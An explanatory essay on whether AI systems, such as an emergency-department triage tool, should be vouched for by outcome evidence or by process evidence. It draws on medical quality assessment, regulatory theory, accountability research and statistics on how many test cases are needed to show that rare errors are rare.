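# Judging AI systems by their outcomes or by their process

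## What it means to vouch for an AI system by its results or by its process

AI assurance means using evidence to give other people justified confidence that a stated claim about an AI system is true. Some of the evidence concerns results, such as error rates, injuries, or money lost and saved, and some concerns the process by which an organisation designed, documented, tested, governed and oversaw the system. A regulator, buyer or auditor deciding whether to rely on the system can look at either kind, but the two do not always support the same conclusion.

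Suppose a hospital is considering an AI tool for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency when they arrive at the emergency department. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), an economic evaluation of one such product in three US emergency departments, describes how it works. The software uses data that staff collect on arrival, including age, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems. From these data, machine-learning models specific to each site estimate three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery, and that they will need admission. If either of the first two passes a threshold, the software recommends one of the two most urgent levels on a five-level scale. Otherwise it recommends one of the other three levels, based on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation within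 seconds and may overrule it.

The vendor brings two files. One holds test results, the other design records, policies and sign-offs.

### What the hospital can learn from each file

The most prominent test result will probably be an AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who later deteriorated than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and found an AUC of 0.874, which is good.

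The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Halving every risk estimate in a well-calibrated model would leave the AUC unchanged but make every estimate wrong. The hospital also has to choose the score at which a patient moves up the queue, and the AUC doesn't help with that choice. Ashour and colleagues modelled the possible effects of AI triage and projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. They present these figures as projections from assumptions, and conclude that a good AUC does not establish that a system improves patient outcomes or is ready for use.

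Results from actual use come closer to what the hospital wants to know. After the three US departments adopted the tool, the share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the evaluation attributes about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool. Revenue rose by $15.4 million. These figures all measure throughput. Sending more patients down the fast track is good if they were not very ill, but length of stay and revenue don't show whether they were. For patient outcomes, the evaluation, some of whose authors work for the vendor, refers readers to an earlier paper, which the hospital should ask for.

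From the design records, the hospital can learn what use the vendor had in mind, whose data went into the model, and who may change it after the sale, none of which a score contains. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises hospitals to ask how the vendor tested and validated the tool for its intended use, how it evaluated biases, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. It also warns that input data drift over time and that vendors update their algorithms. A test result from March describes only the March version, so to judge the tool in April the hospital has to look at the vendor's procedures for updates and then at its own monitoring.

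But the hospital cannot tell from design records, such as a signed validation plan, whether the tool works. A careful team can follow every step of a good procedure and still produce a model that does badly on patients unlike those in its training data.

### Outcomes, proxies and trust

An outcome is a change in the world that people care about for its own sake, such as a death or an avoided death. Outcome-based assurance relies on measurements of outcomes, while process-based assurance relies on how people designed, documented, tested, governed and oversaw the system. Much of what looks like outcome evidence comes from proxies, which are easier to measure and stand in for the outcome itself.

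In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) looked for real-world safety studies and found four, all of rule-based tools and none of machine learning. The studies reported "safe triage" rates of 81% to 97.6%, but none assessed adverse events, so the rates don't show whether patients came to harm. The highest rate came from a Finnish symptom checker whose advice researchers compared with a nurse's assessment of the same 877 patients. The tool matched the nurse exactly in 53.7% of cases and rated the patient less urgent than the nurse did in 17.2%, or 151 cases. The researchers counted 130 of those 151 as safe because they reserved "unsafe" for patients whom the nurse thought urgent and the tool did not. That definition may be sensible, and it explains how the tool could match the nurse in only 53.7% of cases and still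 score 97.6% for safety.

Trust is people's reliance on a tool, while trustworthiness is whether the tool deserves that reliance. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate (2021) calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well and does nothing undesirable when used correctly, and that the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. Buyers tend to forget the condition about people. Tate cites AI systems for reading medical images that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments but, in clinics, raised costs without raising detection rates.

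People can also trust something for reasons that have little to do with whether it is trustworthy. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This may well have persuaded passengers, but a regulator could not use it as evidence that the aircraft was safe. Tate considers a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in a specified context, so assurance always depends on whose confidence is needed, how much, and for what use.

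Patients will never read either file. Those who rely on the tool do so because they assume that someone licensed the hospital and that someone would punish it for buying a bad tool. This is institutional trust, which means relying on a product because of the bodies that test, license, inspect and punish, rather than because the user understands it.

### Donabedian's division

Medicine had a version of this argument about doctors in the 1960s. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005), the physician Avedis Donabedian sorted the ways of judging care into three. An assessor can look at outcomes, meaning recovery, restored function and survival. An assessor can also look at the process of care, and ask whether the doctor took a full history, justified the diagnosis and operated competently. The third way is to look at structure, meaning the equipment, staff qualifications,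 administration and finances of the place where care is given.

Donabedian called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of quality but was wary of them because many things besides care affect whether a patient recovers, some outcomes take decades to appear, and poor overall results don't show where the fault lies. The same problems apply to the triage tool. Deaths in an emergency department, for example, also vary with the flu season and the staffing rota. Judgements of process are, in Donabedian's words, "less stable and less final", but they may be better for deciding whether people are doing the work properly. Structure is the easiest to get information about, but its link to process and outcomes is often weak or unknown.

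Researchers who judged medical care from clinical records could not always tell whether they were rating the care or the record-keeping, and anyone who judges an AI system from the vendor's design file has the same problem. Donabedian reports that one of these researchers, Lembcke, checked a hospital whose pathologist had found uterine hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the womb's lining, in 60 to 65% of tissue samples. The true rate was between 5 and 8%. But poor records were still some evidence of poor care. Another researcher, Rosenfeld, separated faults that might only be poor recording from faults that could not be, and found that hospitals with many of one kind tended to have many of the other.

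Donabedian used three categories, but writers on AI usually use two, with process-based assurance covering both structure and process. The common kinds of AI evidence fit the scheme roughly as follows.

| Evidence | Place in the scheme | What it records | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or test-set score | Proxy for an outcome | Agreement between the system's outputs and reference answers | Whether anyone fares better in use |
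| Trial with patient endpoints | Outcome | Deaths, complications and waits in each group | Why the groups differ; whether the result holds elsewhere |
| Incident rate | Outcome | Harms and near misses that somebody noticed and reported | Unreported harm; causes |
| Model card (a developer's short description of a model) | Mostly process, often with scores inside | The developer's own account of intended use, data and limits | Whether the account is true and complete |
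| Management system | Structure | Roles, policies and review procedures | Whether staff follow them, and whether following them helps |
| Audit | A method, usable on every row above | Findings against stated criteria | Whatever the criteria leave out |

Trials are the rarest of these kinds of evidence in triage. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, randomised 18,000 adults in a busy emergency department equally among an AI-supported system and two conventional scales. Compared with one of those scales, the Manchester Triage System, the odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI support, and the complication rate was 4.42% rather than 10.25%. This is the kind of outcome evidence the hospital would most like to see. But the effect is surprisingly large for a change in the order in which staff see patients,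 and other hospitals would need to repeat the trial before anyone counted on a similar benefit.

The Joint Commission now offers a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI, which assesses an organisation's structures. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, and transparency and training, and that the programme does not validate individual products. Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey was the first network to earn the certification, according to its *HMH becomes first health system to earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026). The certificate is evidence about the organisation that uses AI, so it does not show patients that a particular triage tool is accurate.

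### Where the line blurs

Donabedian did not think process and outcome could be cleanly divided. He suggested thinking of "an unbroken chain" of means and ends, in which each end is the means to a further one. In triage, assigning the right urgency level leads to an earlier examination and then to earlier treatment, which may save a life. Which of these steps an assessor calls the outcome depends largely on how long the assessor can wait.

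Every test result also comes out of a process. In the Finnish study, somebody chose the clinics, took the nurse's judgement as the correct answer, and defined "safe". Different choices would have produced a figure other than 97.6%. So the hospital needs the design records to interpret the test results. Those records will also contain many test results, because a validation report is both a document and a set of measurements.

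Audits can also cover outcomes, process or both, and the terms for them are not settled. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites a distinction between process audits, which examine a provider's governance and quality management, and technology-oriented audits, which examine the system's properties and capabilities. The paper itself reserves "audit" for the examination of outcomes, mostly after deployment, and uses "assurance" for work on both outcomes and process throughout a system's life. It is more convenient to use "audit" broadly, for any examination against stated criteria that ends in a conclusion others can rely on, whether the auditor examines error rates, sign-offs or both.

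Kim and colleagues built a framework that assesses an AI system by both its process and its results. Assessors interview the people around the system about what they did and inspect the data, models and experimental results they produced. The team tried it on a document-tagging tool in a large private firm and a housing-assistance tool in a public agency. They treat the claim that better process causes better outcomes as widely accepted and do not try to show it, noting that a rigorous test would need long studies across many fields. Much of the case for process evidence rests on that claim, which is one reason the choice between process and outcome evidence depends so heavily on circumstances.

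Two similar distinctions are separate from this one. The first is between explaining a single decision and vouching for a system. The tool in the three US departments gives the nurse a plain-language account of each recommendation. This may help with the patient at the desk, but a hospital could collect such accounts for every patient and still not know how often the tool is wrong. Tate includes explanations in assurance where they lead people to rely on the system more appropriately or add to confidence in a specific claim. The second distinction is between training methods, which machine-learning researchers also describe in terms of process and outcome. Ought, an AI research organisation, calls a system process-based if people supervise the steps of its reasoning and outcome-based if they supervise only its final results.

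### Who can see what

The provider is the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market. It sees the training data, the design history and the tests that went badly, but it usually does not learn what happened to the patients unless its customers report back.

By contrast, the deployer, here the hospital, has the patients and their records but knows little about how the model was developed. It may not evaluate the model thoroughly, either. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a brief on US survey data, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 74% evaluated it for bias, but only 57% did so for all or most of their models, and another 21% said they did not know. Accuracy checks were more common, at 82%.

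The user is the triage nurse, who sees individual recommendations and occasionally catches a bad one, but cannot see how often they are wrong. The affected person is the patient, who knows how long the wait was but cannot know how long it would have been without the software. Patients may not know that software was involved. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend telling them, "when appropriate", if AI directly affects their care.

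A regulator sees what providers submit and what others report, with the advantage of looking across many sites. One hospital may have a single odd incident and dismiss it. For the same reason, the Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to report AI safety events confidentially to an independent body, which could find a pattern across institutions.

These parties also need to know different things, so a file that satisfies one may be useless to another. In Tate's account, the vendor needs to know that the product will make money at a tolerable legal risk, the buyer that it is safe and worth the price, the regulator that it complies with the law, and the public that it will not hurt people who never bought it.

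The auditor is supposed to bridge some of these gaps but sees only what others hand over. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that assurance firms regard lack of access to information as a barrier to their work. These firms may need training data, the model itself, or records of how the company manages it. Companies withhold information to protect commercial confidentiality or because they do not see the risks in their own systems, and some fear that sharing too much will weaken their security. Nobody has yet written down what an auditor should be able to ask for. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* reports that the government has since set up a consortium to do this and to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for auditors.

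## Deciding which kind of evidence to require

Before anyone collects evidence about an AI system, somebody has to decide what its provider or deployer must show. Regulators made such decisions about meat, chemicals and railways long before AI. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) drew on that experience in *Management-Based Regulation* to work out when each kind of rule makes sense.

### Three kinds of rule and two tests

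Regulators can intervene when a firm plans its work, when it does the work, or when the results appear. A management rule applies to planning and requires the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, follow the plan. A technology rule applies to the work itself and prescribes the equipment a firm must use or the steps it must take. A performance rule sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. Regulators need outcome evidence to enforce performance rules and process evidence to enforce technology and management rules.

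Food safety shows how a management rule works. US meat inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which does little to detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to analyse the hazards at every stage of processing, identify the points where they could control each one, set a limit for each point, check that they stayed within it, and keep records. The plants choose the limits and methods themselves. The department does not approve their plans in advance, but it can read the records, take samples, and find a plant in violation for a poor plan or for shipping contaminated food.

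Coglianese and Lazer argue that any of the three kinds of rule would work if regulators could find and enforce the right one at no cost. In practice, regulators have to pay for research, monitoring and enforcement. Firms usually know more about their own operations than the government does, but they have little reason to spend money on public goals or to reveal what they know. The choice of rule therefore depends on what the government can learn cheaply, and the framework has two tests for this.

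One test is how easily the government can measure outputs, or a proxy that tracks them closely. The measurement can be indirect, as when a regulator calculates a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs. The other test is how similar the regulated firms are to each other and how little they change over time. If most of them do similar things with stable technology, the government can find one good method and prescribe it.

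| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms varied, or technology changing |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs cheap to measure | Technology or performance rule | Performance rule |
| Outputs costly to measure | Technology rule | Management rule |

The tests narrow the options but do not settle the choice. Even in an industry whose firms are alike, good management may achieve more than the available technology. A management rule works only if firms take the public goal seriously when they plan and then carry out their plans. Massachusetts, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but it does not require them to follow the plans, which stay secret.

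### Three uses of AI, three answers

Banks build their models for detecting fraudulent card payments in different ways and retrain them often, so a regulator would struggle to prescribe a method. But customers usually notice payments they did not make, and a large bank handles enough payments to measure how often its model is wrong. A performance rule would therefore suit this case, but it would have to limit both fraud losses and the share of honest payments that a bank blocks, since a bank could eliminate fraud by refusing every payment.

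Customer service chatbots need a different rule if the goal is for people to know they are talking to a machine. Measuring how many customers a chatbot has fooled would take a lot of work, but any chatbot can display the same notice that it is a machine, whichever model it runs on. A regulator can therefore require the notice, which is a technology rule and easy to check.

AI agents for general office work fail both tests, which makes them a case for a management rule. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that take a goal from the user, then choose their own means, call on other AI systems and act directly, such as by making payments. One company may use an agent to book travel, while another uses one to answer complaints. Because the agent's decisions change with circumstances, it is hard to tell from a single breach whether the same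 service will repeat it.

But the argument for management rules assumes that the firm understands its own hazards better than the government does, which may be false for agents. As Reed and colleagues point out, the developer and the customer each have only part of the necessary knowledge, much like the triage vendor and the hospital. A plan written by the customer alone could be mostly guesswork. A management rule for agents would therefore have to cover the developer too and require it to share what it knows. Reed and colleagues also think that policies for reviewing an agent's decisions are not enough, and that the company using the agent should set technical limits on what it can do.

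### The case for relying on results

People rely on many things that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Sagona, Dai and colleagues, in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*, make the same point about acetaminophen (paracetamol), whose precise mechanism remains unclear. They suggest that AI can earn trust similarly, through a record of "getting it right". The comparison is good, but it supports relying on more than outcomes. In their account, clinical trials and regulatory oversight reinforced the trust that came from decades of use, so someone who takes the drug relies on those institutions as well as on its record.

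A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. They gave it up only after trials showed this was false. A hospital that chose a less accurate triage tool because its reasoning was easier to follow might be making a similar mistake, and some patients could die as a result.

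Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that explanations often fail to provide what people want from them. One common way to explain an opaque model is to build a second, simpler model that shows which variables seem to matter. A doctor who looks at the resulting heat map or decision tree still has to decide whether to trust the second model, because the picture gives no reason to believe that it represents the original.

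Their alternative is computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They take over four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
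- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or some accident of how people built it;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- the judgement of experts.

Only some of this is outcome evidence. The history of implementations draws on how people designed, coded and ran algorithms, and expert judgement covers whatever the expert considers relevant. Durán and Jongsma also add transparency as an indicator, though they deny that it is enough on its own. Their argument is therefore against making explanation a condition of trust, and it still allows plenty of process evidence.

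Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, comes closer to a pure outcome view and puts the question as a probability:

P(S = 1 | B)

Here S equals 1 if the system succeeds at a "contract", which specifies the tasks, the kinds of cases and what counts as success. B is the available evidence about how the system behaves. If testers can draw many cases from the population that matters, they can estimate success directly. If they cannot, because deployment has not begun or nobody has defined success, they have to infer it from tests on other data or tasks. Shen argues that being able to run a system at will is necessary and sufficient for trust, and that seeing inside it is neither. But Shen accepts that seeing inside a model can reduce the test data needed and can help when the contract is vague. Vague contracts are common in practice. For example, researchers studying the Finnish symptom checker had to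 decide for themselves what "safe" meant.

### What a good record leaves out

An algorithm can be accurate on average without settling how a doctor should treat one patient. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups could accept the prediction and say they put safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a reliable algorithm justifies a doctor in believing its result but not, by itself, in acting on it. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, beginning with this gap between belief and action.

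The average may also misrepresent how well a system works for some people. Shen notes that a model that minimises average error can do worse on minority groups. If members of those groups then stop using the service, they drop out of the data for the next version.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies to the charge that preferring interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice". It argues that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot, and that designers have to take this preference into account. This practical objection is strong, because an accurate tool helps nobody if clinicians ignore it. Unlike a test on stored records, a trial in normal working conditions would show whether they do.

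People affected by a decision need grounds to contest it. An insurer's overall error rate is little use to someone who wants to show that the insurer was wrong about them. Sagona and colleagues describe a lawsuit in which the families of two elderly patients who died accuse UnitedHealthcare of denying care with an AI tool that was wrong 90% of the time. The families claim that the insurer kept using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures, even if nine in ten appeals succeeded, the insurer would reverse fewer than two denials in every thousand, and the tool would look very accurate to anyone who judged it by its reversals.

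Giving people explanations does not fully solve this problem either. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* describes a conflict between explainability and trust, because a decision-maker has to keep questioning a system to use its explanations well, but trusting the system means no longer questioning it. One solution it suggests is to have different people do the trusting and the questioning. In a hospital, the nurse could rely on the triage tool during a shift while a separate team examined its reasons in disputed cases.

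A method that depends on counting outcomes works even less well for rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986, and Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, say that this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because a craft that fails on one flight in ten will still complete nine in a row about 39% of the time. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2002), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, report a related point from a workshop of US regulators and researchers. An agency can measure what comes out of a smokestack, but it has to predict how a nuclear plant would perform in an accident, often from a computer simulation. The agency may then prescribe how to build the simulation, which removes much of the freedom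 that a performance rule was meant to give.

Even when outcomes are common and easy to count, a harm can be counted only after someone has suffered it. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The way it then recovered debts from them did serious long-term damage, according to Reed and colleagues. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence, which settled who was responsible but came too late to prevent the damage.

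### Whether process rules produce safety or information

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on process. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, object that its detailed requirements for governance and oversight turn compliance into box-ticking. A regulator can confirm that a company ran a test, completed a document or reported an incident without judging whether any of it was done well. Whether the requirements improve safety depends on how well legislators predicted which processes would prevent harm. Reed and colleagues think the Act requires both too much and too little, because a requirement that makes sense for credit scoring may be wrong for content moderation, while risks that nobody foresaw in 2024 fall outside the strictest duties. The Act mostly requires organisations that use AI to take care, for example by monitoring the system, rather than to guarantee that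 no harm will follow.

Outcome rules would not entirely avoid this problem. European data protection law and British financial regulation both require results, and in theory the reason a firm failed to deliver them is irrelevant. In practice, Reed and colleagues find, regulators publish guidance, treat firms that follow it more leniently, and struggle to justify a heavy penalty for an isolated failure at a firm with good controls. The duty to achieve a result becomes something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute obligation. A regulator who chooses an outcome rule may therefore still end up examining processes.

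Casper and colleagues defend process rules on different grounds. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Scientific uncertainty can be a reason to delay a substantive rule, since a mistaken ban may do harm, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce information that regulators lack. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registering the most advanced models, reporting on risk assessments, monitoring systems after release, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

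Without these duties, companies have reasons to avoid learning about problems or writing them down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms about engineers who describe a design fault in an email, because an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. Reed and colleagues see the same incentive, since a firm that monitors closely creates evidence against itself and one that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. If the law requires every developer to keep records that regulators and courts can read, a company can no longer protect itself by not writing things down.

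Developers might reply that 15 new duties would be a burden and would lead to stricter regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading companies have already promised to carry out some of the most demanding duties, such as risk assessments, and that stricter regulation would follow only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence is supposed to influence policy. The second answer is better, because a promise from OpenAI or Google DeepMind is little evidence of what the same work would cost a small developer. Many of the proposed duties, however, would apply only to the most advanced systems.

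The two positions are largely compatible, because a process rule can fail to make a system safe and still reveal that the system is dangerous. To do that, the rule must produce something that an outsider can examine. A signed statement that testing took place is very weak evidence. A regulator can instead require the test results, the method and the list of failures, which are much stronger evidence. Finding out whether management rules also improve safety requires separate evidence about how firms behave under them.

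### What people do when they must answer for results or for method

The choice between process and outcome also affects the people being judged, who may work differently if they know the criteria. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) told some participants that they would have to justify how they reached their judgements, told others that only the accuracy of their results would count, and did not hold a third group accountable. Participants who had to justify their method were better calibrated than the third group, meaning that the probabilities they gave were closer to how often they turned out to be right. Those accountable only for results gave noisier judgements.

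Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review of this research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy, more concerned with the process than with a particular outcome, and have a legitimate reason to ask. People who already know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. Both problems arise when an auditor publishes a fixed checklist and arrives after the product launch, because the developers know what the auditor wants and have already made their decisions.

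A larger experiment had a different result. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be held accountable for their accuracy (outcome), for reasoning in the recommended way (process), for both, or for neither. All three accountable groups beat the control group on average. But the outcome group was more accurate than the process group, and the gap grew over time. The process group shared knowledge more effectively, so people who read their explanations made better forecasts themselves. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

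Time and feedback probably explain much of the difference. Over ten months, forecasters could see how their predictions turned out and learn from the results, which people in a short laboratory session cannot do. If the same holds for AI, teams whose systems produce quick and frequent results should be judged mainly on those results, and teams guarding against rare events mainly on their methods. But applying a finding about individual forecasters to companies with lawyers and shareholders is a considerable leap.

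### A decision table

The table below lists questions for a regulator or buyer, based on these arguments. It relies more on reasoning than on measured effects. Coglianese and colleagues describe a workshop where several participants thought performance standards were preferable in most situations but recognised that there was little empirical evidence for this.

The rows will sometimes favor different kinds of evidence, and the severity of a failure should then count for more. If failure would be disastrous and a known design works well, prescribing that design may be safer. A regulator can soften such a rule with an equivalency clause, which lets a firm use another method if the firm shows that it performs as well.

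The last row concerns change. Broad principles last longer than detailed rules, but they are harder to enforce and take more work to supervise. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting mostly with principles for the most advanced AI systems and making the requirements more specific as knowledge improves. They also recommend close oversight of how developers comply and building up the regulator's expertise. This approach assumes, among other things, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators can judge those practices better than they could write them.

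| Factor | Favours outcome evidence | Favours process evidence | What to ask for if outcomes are not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of events | Errors are common enough to count | The feared event may never occur in testing | Near-miss reports; predictions of failure and the assumptions behind them |
| Severity | Mistakes are small and reversible | One failure could kill or could spread quickly | Approval before use; technical limits on what the system can do |
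| Delay | Results arrive within days or weeks | Harm takes years to appear | Early proxies, with a duty to follow up |
| Measurability | People agree on a measure and an outsider can collect it | The goal is vague, or those harmed rarely complain | Written definitions of success and harm; a workable route of appeal |
| Variety of uses | Users differ but share a measurable goal | Users have different goals, so no single measure fits | A hazard analysis for each use, with information from the developer |
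| Capacity to adapt | Firms can find and improve their own methods | Firms lack the staff to find a method, or nobody yet knows what result to require | Codes of practice for small firms; broad duties under close supervision |

According to the table, the hospital should require both kinds of evidence for its triage tool, but at different times. It will soon have plenty of data on waiting times and wrongly sorted patients, so it can use those results to decide whether to use the tool more widely. A missed emergency is rarer and cannot be undone, so the hospital should review the vendor's design records before using the tool on any patients.

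## Measuring outcomes and the ways measures mislead

Before the hospital can judge its triage tool by results, someone has to turn "the tool is safe" into a claim that a count of cases could disprove. The claim might be that version 4.2 makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases among adults arriving at this emergency department. A dangerous error could mean assigning one of the two least urgent levels to a patient who needs intensive care or emergency surgery within six hours.

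### From a claim to a test

Even this wording doesn't specify the denominator. If one arrival in 50 is critically ill, a tool that makes one dangerous error per 10,000 arrivals misses one critically ill patient in 200. Both figures describe the same tool, but the second sounds much worse.

To measure outcomes, doctors have to find out what happened to each patient, usually from records some weeks later, and preferably without knowing what the tool recommended. The hospital must also decide whether to count the tool's recommendation or the level the nurse finally assigned. If the tool runs without showing nurses its recommendations, a bad one cannot hurt anyone, but the test doesn't show whether nurses would catch the tool's mistakes or copy them.

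An error rate also means little without something to compare it with. A rate of one in 10,000 would be an improvement if nurses working alone make the same error once in 2,000 cases, but worse if they make it once in 50,000. The test cases also have to come from the population on which the hospital will use the tool. Testing on every patient who arrives over several months is better than testing only on those with complete records, because someone who arrives unconscious may have almost no record.

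Once these choices are written down, the hospital can work out the sample size, run the test and, if the tool passes, keep measuring while staff use it. Banks routinely do this last step through backtesting, which compares a model's forecasts with what later happened.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the tool makes a dangerous error with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, so an error in one makes an error in another no more likely. The chance of getting through n cases without an error is

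(1 − p)^n

A tool exactly at the limit, with p = 1/10,000, would get through 100 cases without an error 99% of the time, so a clean run of 100 is almost no evidence. The tester needs enough cases that such a tool would rarely pass by luck. By convention, "rarely" means 5% of the time, which is where the phrase "95% confidence" comes from:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

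With p = 0.0001, n is 29,956, so the hospital needs about 30,000 cases without a dangerous error. For small p, n is close to 3/p.

If the hospital wants to allow one error, it has to add the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

This equation has no equally simple solution, but a computer finds that n is about 47,400.

| Limit in the claim | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
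|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |

The hospital has to choose a column before it starts the test. Suppose a team plans for no errors, sees one, and then extends the test to 47,400 cases. A tool whose error rate is exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, with a combined probability of about 7.6%. The team can no longer claim 95% confidence, because that requires a probability of at most 5%.

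Good tools also often fail tests that allow no errors. A tool with half the permitted error rate would pass a 30,000-case test only 22% of the time. A tool with a tenth of the permitted rate would pass 74% of the time, or 92% if the test used 47,400 cases and allowed one error. A vendor that trusts its product may therefore prefer the longer test, if it can find enough cases.

All of these numbers assume that the test cases are independent, which is often untrue of real test sets. Suppose a vendor reaches 30,000 cases by taking 300 patient histories and rewording each in 100 ways. If the tool always gets either every version of a history right or every version wrong, the vendor has effectively run only 300 tests, which support a limit of 1 in 100.

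Usually the overlap is less extreme. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With clusters of 100 and a correlation of 0.05, 30,000 cases are equivalent to about 5,000 independent cases, which support a limit of about 1 in 1,700. The correction is rough for very rare errors, and testers seldom know ρ in advance. They can reduce the overlap by collecting cases from more patients, days and hospitals, but this costs far more than rewording old cases.

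An update can void the record, because all 30,000 cases come from the old version. A department with 80,000 visits a year needs four and a half months to collect that many cases, so if the vendor updates the model every three months, the test never finishes. The hospital could freeze the version during the test and go without fixes, or run stored cases through each new version. Rerunning stored cases takes little effort, but they gradually stop resembling current patients, and developers who see them often enough may end up fitting the model to them.

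### Driving before and after mass use

Some outcomes are too rare for any practical test to measure. For example, confirming aviation's target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take about three billion failure-free hours. Deaths from self-driving cars once looked almost as hard to measure.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were reliable. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, their best-known result is that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula above gives the same answer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. GlobalSpec reported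 Paddock as saying at the time that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Some comparisons would have taken hundreds of billions of miles, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

Most of the miles since then have come from a commercial taxi service. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction was 95%. Waymo's figures imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The low count may be partly luck, but even 9 crashes would have been a reduction of 84%.

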